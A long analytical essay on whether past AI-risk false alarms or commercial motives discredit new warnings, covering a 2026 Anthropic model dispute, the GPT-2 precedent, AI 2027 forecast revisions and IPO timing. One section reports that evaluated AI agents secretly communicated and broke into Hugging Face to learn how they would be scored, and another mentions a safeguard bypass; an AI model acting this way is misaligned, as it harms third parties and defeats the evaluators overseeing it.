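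Three days later, on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it shut off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the method, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass.

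Mike Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt that the tip had come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. He thought it remarkable that venture capitalists who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now cheering as Trump did it. He wrote that, from what he had heard in the industry, Mythos was good and useful but not magical.

The GPT-2 story resurfaced on X in late June, during this dispute. An exchange involving Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a prominent accelerationist, included a remark that this was the "second time" he "cried wolf". "He" is presumably Amodei, and the first time GPT-2. But the government had raised the alarm in June, while Anthropic was arguing that the danger was small. The critics' best reply is that Anthropic had spent the spring telling officials how dangerous such models were, so it could hardly complain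 when they acted on those warnings.

By 27 June, Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, but Fable 5 was still restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The government then lifted the remaining restrictions, which ended the dispute (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). Users were to begin regaining access on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

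The episode also drew a criticism that does not depend on whether Anthropic's claims about Mythos were true. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Anthropic and the government concentrate control of AI in a few powerful companies when they limit access, and that they neglect measures that would help society withstand attacks.

The administration revised its view more clearly than anyone else in the dispute. Marcus grew more hostile to Anthropic between April and June, but he had doubted the scale of the danger throughout. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization concerned with AI risk, helped spread the alarm with a video a few days after the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later answered critics who thought him too alarmist and said he was "50/50" on whether they were right.

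### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI reported that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The computer scientist John Thickstun responded with the GPT-2 story in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* and asked who benefits when OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is.

GPT-2 is a poor precedent for this case. In 2019 OpenAI warned about what people might do with a model, whereas in 2026 it described something its agents had already done to another company. The Air Force drone story is a closer comparison because it was also a report of an AI system doing something alarming. The only evidence for that story was one man's account, and it was discredited when he withdrew it.

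The Hugging Face story at first rested on OpenAI's account alone, but in August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation would score them. The break-in was real, but the agents' behavior looks more like specification gaming than a machine rebellion.

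Thickstun's question about who benefits is still fair to ask about how OpenAI told the story, but the answer is less obvious than it was in 2019. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### How well the precedent predicted

People who treated GPT-2 as a precedent in April would have predicted Anthropic's conduct fairly well. The company put a model of the same class on sale two months after its announcement, compared with nine months for OpenAI, and no catastrophe followed. The precedent also drew attention to a real fault in both announcements, because outsiders at first had to take each company's word for what its model could do.

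The GPT-2 precedent was much less useful for judging the model. Outside tests showed that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws and a smaller, uncertain one in finding them, whereas the comparison with GPT-2 suggested it would be unremarkable. Writers at The Economist and The Decoder avoided this mistake because they mentioned GPT-2 but also looked at what was different. Dismissing Mythos because of the resemblance could have had practical consequences, since it gave organizations one less reason to promptly follow the AI Security Institute's advice to install security updates regularly, control access and keep good logs.

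Newport's rule of waiting for independent evidence worked better, because the evidence did arrive. But waiting was safe partly because Anthropic was keeping the model away from most attackers.

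## Does a record of false alarms discredit new warnings?

Critics who compared Mythos with GPT-2 were making one version of a more general argument, that people should discount AI warnings because earlier ones failed. Few of them spell it out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which reconstructs three skeptical arguments premise by premise, does not include it. A fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

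1. The earlier warnings were false.
2. They are typical of AI risk claims.
3. New warnings come from the same source or rely on the same method.
4. New warnings therefore deserve little belief.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable. People stop trusting a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast.

### Were the earlier warnings false?

The first premise is true of the drone story and the ransomware figure. It is false of the blackmail experiments, whose results stand, and doubtful for GPT-2, because OpenAI said only that people might misuse the model.

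Warnings about what might happen are hard to score. Suppose an expert issues ten unrelated warnings and gives each disaster a 10% chance. If those odds are right, about nine of the ten disasters will not happen. A critic who counts those nine as false alarms will give a perfect forecaster a failure rate of 90%. But no single outcome can refute a forecast of 10%, so a forecaster who makes only one has given little evidence of accuracy.

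A disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. When little went wrong at the new year, many people decided that the "Y2K bug" had been a panic. Defenders of AI safety research like to cite this example, but it supports them less clearly than they suggest, since many small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. One can test such a defense by looking at what happened where nobody took the precaution. In GPT-2's case, anyone could download the full model after November 2019, and no disaster followed.

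Some critics extend the list of false alarms to much older technologies. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. The blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, replies that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution, and machines did put textile workers out of work. But algon33 also thinks the innovations were worth having, so the reply supports the old warnings as predictions of change but gives much less support to anyone who wanted to stop the change. The post also gives no evidence for some of its claims, such as that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

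### Famous failures as a sample

The second premise, that the failed warnings are typical, is the weakest. Debunked stories are often famous because someone debunked them, and a critic who collects them is selecting warnings that failed. Such a list, however long, does not show what share of all warnings were false.

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey describe a related mistake, the "weak man" fallacy, in which someone refutes a real but poor argument and then treats the better arguments on that side as beaten too. A straw man, by contrast, is a position that the opponent does not hold. The drone story is a good example of a weak man, since Hamilton really told it but researchers who worry about losing control of AI had not built their case on it. Scott Alexander argued in a 2014 essay that weak men are effective because they damage the reputation of a whole group, including members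 who never made the bad argument.

Critics can still fairly attack a poor argument if it is influential or its author is a leader in the field, so GPT-2 is a better example for them than the drone.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said on a panel in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Around the same time, a writer who defends AI safety research asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed. She received none that she thought qualified.

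She found that critics mostly cited calls for regulation, which are different from predictions of disaster without it. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a catastrophe. Neither did that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, signed by many AI scientists and executives. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so its absence can't prove him wrong before 2043.

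This defense has several weaknesses. Most of the writer's followers shared her views, as she acknowledged, and she set a high bar for a failed prediction. One reply pointed her to a 2023 report in which a nonprofit, The Future Society, proposed strict controls on a class of models it thought could pose an existential risk. Meta had already published a model large enough to belong to that class. She considered the report a mistake that contributed to the problem Roose described, but not a prediction. Yet the public will also take a demand for emergency measures to mean that danger is close, whether or not anyone gives a date. And a warning without a date, such as OpenAI's wider 2019 forecast of misuse, can never clearly fail. To her credit, she accepted a deadline, writing that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the field cried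 wolf.

Other critics cite fears from the whole history of technology. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel as Roose, said that people had once expected trains, electricity and much else to end the world. People did fear trains and electricity, but they feared much smaller harms. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. In 1889, New Yorkers wanted overhead electric wires buried after a lineman died on them in public view, which was a sensible reaction to a real hazard.

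*On AI Doom*, a blog post, makes a better case for looking at history. If every generation had produced well-argued fears that the world was about to end, it would be rational to largely disregard the current ones, however reasonable they sounded. But the post finds that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons, which leaves a very short record to generalize from. That record also can't include a warning that came true, because nobody would be left to note it. Survivors will always find that every extinction warning so far has failed, whether the danger was imaginary or they were lucky. People do survive smaller disasters, so the record of those warnings can include ones that came true.

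The record of past warnings is mixed. When Alexander responded in 2024 to the comparison between AI fears and old fears about coffee, he listed dangers that people had taken too lightly, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. He argued that one groundless fear proves only that groundless fears exist, which everyone already knew. To cast doubt on AI risk this way, a critic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done this. He also noted that his own side makes the same kind of argument. People who worry about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

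Alexander's objection is weaker against a skeptic who mentions coffee as a reminder of many similar cases. John Mueller has cataloged a long list of failed catastrophe forecasts, and people reasonably rely on rough memories when they have no statistics. Such a skeptic would still have to count the warnings that came true. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further than Alexander and write that any argument for skepticism that uses the past to predict AI's future "stands on shaky ground". Safety researchers would be unwise to reject all predictions based on the past, since they often forecast AI progress by extending past trends.

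### How far one walk-back should move a reader

Probability theory can show how much a famous walk-back should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the field of AI risk research is unreliable and a 70% chance that it is sound. The reader then hears about a famous walk-back. The chance of the field producing one might be 95% if it is unreliable and still 80% if it is sound, because any field that issues many warnings gets some wrong, and critics will find the most embarrassing ones.

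The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, by 1.19 gives 0.51, a probability of about 34%. That is four percentage points higher than the reader's starting probability of 30%. Four such stories, treated as independent, would raise it only to 46%.

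Suppose someone draws 20 warnings at random from a complete list and finds that 10 were false. If an unreliable field gets 70% of its warnings wrong and a sound one 20%, exactly 10 false warnings would be unusual for either, but about 15 times as likely for the unreliable field.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the field is unreliable | Probability if it is sound | Reader's belief that it is unreliable |
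|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| One famous walk-back | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| 10 of 20 random warnings were false | 3.1% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 8 of 20 random warnings were false | 0.4% | 2.2% | 7% |

The last row shows why the total matters. Eight false warnings out of 20 would make the reader trust the field more than before. A critic who names eight false warnings tells the reader very little without also saying how many warnings there were to choose from.

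A critic could object that 80% is too high. If a sound field had only a 20% chance of producing a famous walk-back, a single one would raise the reader's belief to 67%. The 20% figure might be right for a small field that publishes a few careful reports a year. But AI warnings come from companies, academics, soldiers, campaigners and bloggers, and a field that gets one warning in five wrong has a 99% chance of at least one wrong warning in any 20.

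A survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025 provides some evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The organizers set the questions beforehand, so nobody could select only the failed forecasts afterward.

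The forecasters overestimated some developments and underestimated others. Their median forecast for the best score on a test of software repairs was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. On a set of hacking tasks they expected 62%, and models reached 82%. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. They expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, about three times the true figure. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

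These results count against the idea that worried people always exaggerate. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, though, because many questions were about test scores, and a company's risk rating is a judgment about possible harm rather than a harm that occurred. Most of the forecasters also heard about the survey through one organization's newsletter and posts on X, so they may not be typical of the field.

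### One speaker or many

A colonel, an AI company and a business school have little in common as sources. Hamilton's mistake in a London conference talk is not evidence about how well OpenAI judged the misuse of text generators, and neither case shows how MIT Sloan counted ransomware attacks. A critic might answer that all three had the same incentive to exaggerate, because the public rewards frightening claims. That argument does not depend on the track record, since it would apply equally if every past warning had come true.

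The third premise is much stronger when the same person gives both warnings, as in Marcus's comparison of Mythos with GPT-2, since Amodei had a part in both. Someone who has overstated a danger once may do so again, and readers who have only that person's word should allow for it. But once outsiders had tested Mythos, their results were better evidence about the model than anything Amodei had said seven years before.

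A track record can also make a speaker more credible. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a forecast of the next five years called "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who overlooked the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander had an interest in praising the old forecast, because he was introducing a new one he had written with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo evaluated the essay himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Still, anyone who holds GPT-2 against Amodei should be willing to give Kokotajlo some credit for a forecast that did well.

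### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

People can doubt a warning and still have good reason to act on it. If a precaution costs $1 and would avert a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. Suppose a reader gives a warning a 10% chance of being right, then decides that the field is unreliable and lowers this to 2%. The reader now thinks the warning is almost certainly wrong, but the precaution still averts an expected loss of $2, which is twice its cost.

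By the same arithmetic, officials who acted on every warning with exactly a 1% chance of being right would respond to about 99 false alarms for each real one and still break even. A long list of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that officials should have ignored the warnings. That also depends on how much the responses cost and how bad a missed disaster would have been.

Critics can reasonably reply that the costs of precautions add up. If a government takes 200 precautions that cost 1 each, and each guards against a 0.5% chance of losing 100, it spends 200 to avert an expected loss of 100, even though each precaution may have looked cheap when officials considered it alone.

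They can also object that people could defend almost any alarm this way. If the possible loss were ten million instead of 100, the precaution would be worth taking at odds of one in ten million, and nobody can tell a danger that unlikely from an imaginary one. Anyone who struggles to show that a disaster is probable can describe a bigger disaster instead, so the calculation is worth little without some independent evidence for both the probability and the size of the loss.

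The case for a precaution also depends on how well it works and how much harm it does. If a precaution that always works is justified by a 1% chance of disaster, one that works half the time needs a 2% chance. OpenAI's nine-month delay of GPT-2 did little harm. An industry-wide halt to work on the most advanced models would be far more disruptive, partly because it would also delay useful products, so justifying it would take much better evidence or a much larger danger. False alarms may also do harm if they make people slower to respond to the next warning.

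### What a fair score would need

A fair score of AI warnings would start with a list compiled before the outcomes were known. Each entry would need a date, an observable event and preferably a probability. Warnings that led to effective precautions would need separate treatment, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the precautions.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) follows part of this method. It grades the claims in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and labels some wrong and others open or pending. The scorer also declined to count two claims as successes even though headlines seemed to support them. But the scorecard covers only one author, and his essay was scored because it was already famous.

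The list would also have to include predictions by skeptics, because a reader deciding whom to believe needs to know whether the skeptics were more accurate. Epoch AI mentions a study that found that experienced forecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work. Underestimates like this never appear in collections of debunked AI risk stories.

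Skeptics change their minds too. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2023 that language models would not destroy the human race, but in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he explained why he had since become more worried. He attributed the gloomy tone of one recent post to a bad mood, because his rabbit was sick. Neither skeptics nor their critics should make too much of it when someone on the other side changes their mind.

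### The revisions of AI 2027

They did celebrate one such change. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superhuman during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI companies slow down. In the other, they keep racing and a superintelligent AI destroys humanity.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, which is different from thinking that it would probably happen by then. To illustrate with invented numbers, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spread the other 50% over later decades. 2027 is the most likely year in this forecast, even though there is an 80% chance that it will not happen that year. The median, the date by which there is an even chance that it will have happened, is the end of 2030.

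Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had median forecasts later than 2027 when they published. The table shows when each of them expected AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for the last row, the same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
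|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

In November 2025, Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as an admission of failure and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The following January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

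The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger. The complaint is correct, but Kokotajlo's median had still moved back by more than two years. The group admitted that it had not reported the comparable figures very prominently. Naming a forecast after a year also makes this kind of mistake more likely.

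Marcus was also right that progress had lagged behind the scenario. In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on the test of software repairs was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The result for the length of coding task that AI could complete depended on which of the group's forecasts was used for comparison. That length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

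Some of Marcus's predictions were safer than others. In 2025 he said that the future would very probably not go as *AI 2027* described. That is almost certain for any scenario with so much detail, so he deserves little credit for it. But he also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term. People can check that claim when the term ends in January 2029, if they agree on what counts as AGI.

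The forecasters began to reverse course in April 2026, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

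Their main evidence was a report on Anthropic by METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario that critics had dismissed. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters had seriously underestimated how much AI would speed up progress, though critics had accused them of exaggerating it.

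The evidence for this revision has weaknesses too. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR had concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report left out the supporting evidence, so outsiders have to take that conclusion on trust, as they did with much of what OpenAI said in 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

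Neither the revisions of 2025 nor the November revision proves whether *AI 2027* was right, because the forecasters were changing their minds about something that had not yet happened. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but swings of this size show how uncertain the forecasts are. Kokotajlo pushed his median back by more than two years between April 2025 and January 2026, and by November he again expected rapid change in 2027, so any date he gives could be off by several years.

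That uncertainty matters for policy because Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause, which would be one of the most expensive precautions anyone has proposed for AI. They have at least made a testable forecast. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and without a deliberate slowdown to explain its absence, critics can cite a missed forecast whose date and definition the forecasters chose in advance.

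## Does a commercial motive discredit a warning?

Critics who make the motive argument don't have to wait for a forecast to fail, because they object to the speaker's reasons for making it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warnings make a company's product look powerful, or invite rules that hurt its rivals.
2. The company knows this.
3. It would therefore issue the warnings whether or not the danger was real.
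4. So its warnings are not evidence of danger.

Critics usually leave the third premise unstated, and it is the hardest to establish. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous (all numbers here are invented). An adviser with nothing to gain would warn 80% of the time if the model was dangerous and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a warning raises the reader's estimate to 67%. A company that profits from fear might warn 90% of the time if the model was dangerous and 60% if it wasn't. The ratio is then 1.5, and a warning raises the estimate only to 27%. If the company would warn just as often either way, its warning is worthless as evidence and the estimate stays at 20%. Even then the estimate shouldn't fall below 20%, because a motive to warn doesn't make the warning evidence of safety.

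### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

The journalist Brian Merchant described how fear can sell software in an April 2023 interview, Hendrix's *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (2023). He said managers who hear that AI will transform their industry buy it to keep competitors from getting ahead, whether or not they know it works. He compared this to earlier automation scares, including one that led to hearings in Congress more than 50 years ago. He didn't know whether OpenAI was consciously using fear this way. According to a passage that seems to come from his later report on the industry, quoted in the MetaFilter forum discussion *Moderate apocalypses*, many people at OpenAI clearly do believe in the risks, but the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". If so, the commercial benefit can't show that the belief is fake.

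Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the warnings distract lawmakers. Cigarette companies asked for more research when scientists linked smoking to disease in the 1950s, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while Europe was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them stopped work. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

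The contrast with tobacco also gives a reason to doubt that warnings are good for business. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and those companies presumably understood their customers. AI may be an exception, since a model that can break into a bank's network can probably also write the bank's software, whereas the risk of cancer doesn't make cigarettes more appealing to smokers.

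David Sacks made the regulatory-capture charge in October 2025, in reply to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pietsch reported that Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. According to this charge, Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that only a large company can easily follow.

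These theories predict different behavior.

| If the warnings are meant as | The company should | It would count against the theory if the company |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warn most when it seeks customers or investors | Toned its warnings down at such times |
| Distraction | Prefer voluntary rules, or rules about the distant future | Backed binding rules that apply now |
| Regulatory capture | Back rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Opposed such rules, or exempted small rivals |

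Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings helped companies escape binding rules, and Sacks thinks they led to binding rules. Both could be right about different laws. But if a critic counts every law and every failure to pass one as a success for the companies' strategy, no legislative outcome could count against the critic's theory.

### Why a walk-back does not prove insincerity

Critics use debunked stories to support the second and third premises. They argue that if OpenAI had really feared GPT-2, it would not have published the model nine months later. But people who make an honest mistake also change course when they learn more, and OpenAI said from the start that it was unsure of its decision to withhold the model.

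The ransomware paper fits the motive argument better than any other debunked story, because two of its four authors worked for a cybersecurity company. But security researchers refuted its figure by checking its labels and sources, not by citing the authors' employer. If the labels and the counting had been sound, the figure would have been right no matter who paid for it.

Better evidence of insincerity would come from internal documents, or from what the same people said before they had anything to sell. It would also help to know whether they kept warning when it cost them money.

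### What OpenAI's founders said before they had a product

Sam Altman was warning about the dangers of AI years before he had a product to advertise. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI launched that December, and in 2019 he told an audience that it had never made any revenue and had no idea how it might.

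Merchant, who collected this history in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, still sees a business purpose. He suggests that Altman and Musk used the threat of dangerous AI to hold back Google, which then dominated the field, and to attract researchers and money. He cites a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He also cites one from November, in which Musk wrote that there was "a lot of value" in having the public root for them.

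The emails show that both men thought about competition and publicity, but not that either warned of a danger he didn't believe in. Altman raised his worry in private, where it could not impress customers. However, he was proposing a joint venture to a very rich man who had already called AI "our biggest existential threat", so he had a reason to sound worried.

Altman said less about extinction as OpenAI grew, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention it. The theory that such warnings are advertising predicts the opposite, because by then he had far more to sell. A critic could answer that he talked about extinction while he needed to attract donors and researchers, then stopped when it might bring regulation. He may also have changed his mind.

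Most large sellers of AI did not join in the talk of extinction, as we would expect them to if it helped sell AI in general. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, has compared AI to a microwave oven. The newsletter The State of AI proposes a narrower motive, that the warnings have set Anthropic apart from its competitors. This is more plausible, because a selling point for one company need not work for the whole industry.

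### What the warnings cost

Anthropic gave up some sales when it withheld Claude Mythos from the public for two months in 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much. Some critics suspect the company wasn't ready to offer the model widely anyway. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from recent sales, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg story summarized by Kahn, so the delay did no visible lasting damage.

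The June export directive, which took Anthropic's two newest models offline, more clearly hurt the company. In the PBS interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), Cal Newport said that after its warnings about Mythos, Anthropic "got what they were asking for". But harm from a warning is little evidence of whether the speaker was sincere unless the speaker expected it, because a cynical company can misjudge the effect of a scare and suffer for it, as an honest company can for telling the truth.

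OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold when Kahn wrote in August. The pause is better evidence of concern than a blog post about risk, because pausing delays the company's own products. But OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and needed to show that it was responding.

A company's lobbying is easier to check than its beliefs. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to write binding safety rules for advanced AI. OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that its warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, but it fits quite well with the idea that they are advertising, since talking about danger costs a company much less than complying with rules.

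Sacks aimed his charge at Anthropic, which has favored more regulation. When he repeated it in August 2026, Dario Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Amodei said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or covered only the most advanced models. Anyone can check this against the text of the bills, and any such exemptions seriously weaken the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush startups.

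The exemptions don't fully answer the charge. A startup that grows past the threshold will face rules that Anthropic already has the staff to handle, and Kahn, who defends regulation, concedes that large firms usually find compliance easier. Sacks also objects to any agency that would hold models back until it approved them, with or without exemptions. But that is an argument about whether the rules do more good than harm, and its strength doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

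### The share offerings of 2026

Timing seems to be the critics' best evidence. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) observed that within about two weeks both companies had published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. Anthropic warned in a report called "When AI builds itself" that AI might become able to design its own successors and that people could lose control of it.

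Anthropic had a reason to impress investors. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) found nearly $900 billion in spending commitments in Anthropic's financial disclosures. But a company that issues warnings all year will have issued one near any date a critic picks. A better test is whether the warnings became more frequent or more extreme as the offering approached.

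Newport's own account of that period is mixed. He told PBS that AI executives had warned relentlessly about the loss of white-collar jobs through the fall and winter, then backed off around the time OpenAI and Anthropic started talking to bankers. Altman said he had been wrong about jobs. Amodei, who had predicted that AI would automate half of new white-collar jobs, now said he had meant parts of those jobs. The companies then turned to self-improving AI. This sequence fits the advertising theory poorly, because software that can replace an employee much more obviously appeals to buyers than software that might escape human control. It was also odd to drop the job warnings if fear attracts investors, or to publish the June report if fear repels them. Newport called the pattern "pretty erratic" and took it as a sign that nobody was following a grand strategy.

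In September, Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the public warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from the company. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The State of AI pointed out that such statements had until then had unusually few consequences for Anthropic, and that the company would soon have to describe its risks in a document signed by its officers and directors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described the end of civilization as an extraordinary risk factor.

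Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This is good evidence that the company was not telling the public one thing and investors another. It is weaker evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits, and leaving this one out after Hubinger's post would have been reckless. The filing also showed that Anthropic was worried about its regulatory future, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. That fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic expects to benefit from regulation, although it may want some rules and fear others.

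Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and the shares jumped on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). So the warnings did not scare investors off. It is much harder to say whether they attracted any, since the company's revenue had multiplied within a year.

### Warnings from people with less to sell

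Coxon gave up his job before he spoke. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported similar fears from other researchers, who said the leading companies were racing ahead while safety fell behind. Someone who resigns may still own shares or want attention, but is unlikely to give up a job just to advertise the former employer.

Coxon's warning may still be poorly supported. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring signs of danger. This is a better objection than a guess about his motives, because readers can see what evidence is missing and Coxon can try to provide it.

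Others who warn of extinction have never depended on an AI company for their living. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, is an academic. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos, sells nothing. Academics and institutes also have incentives, because they compete for grants and attention, but the charge of promoting a product doesn't apply to them.

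Sacks has a different explanation for outside groups. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of organizations funded by a few wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, which found that those donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, replied that it also sees enormous potential in AI.

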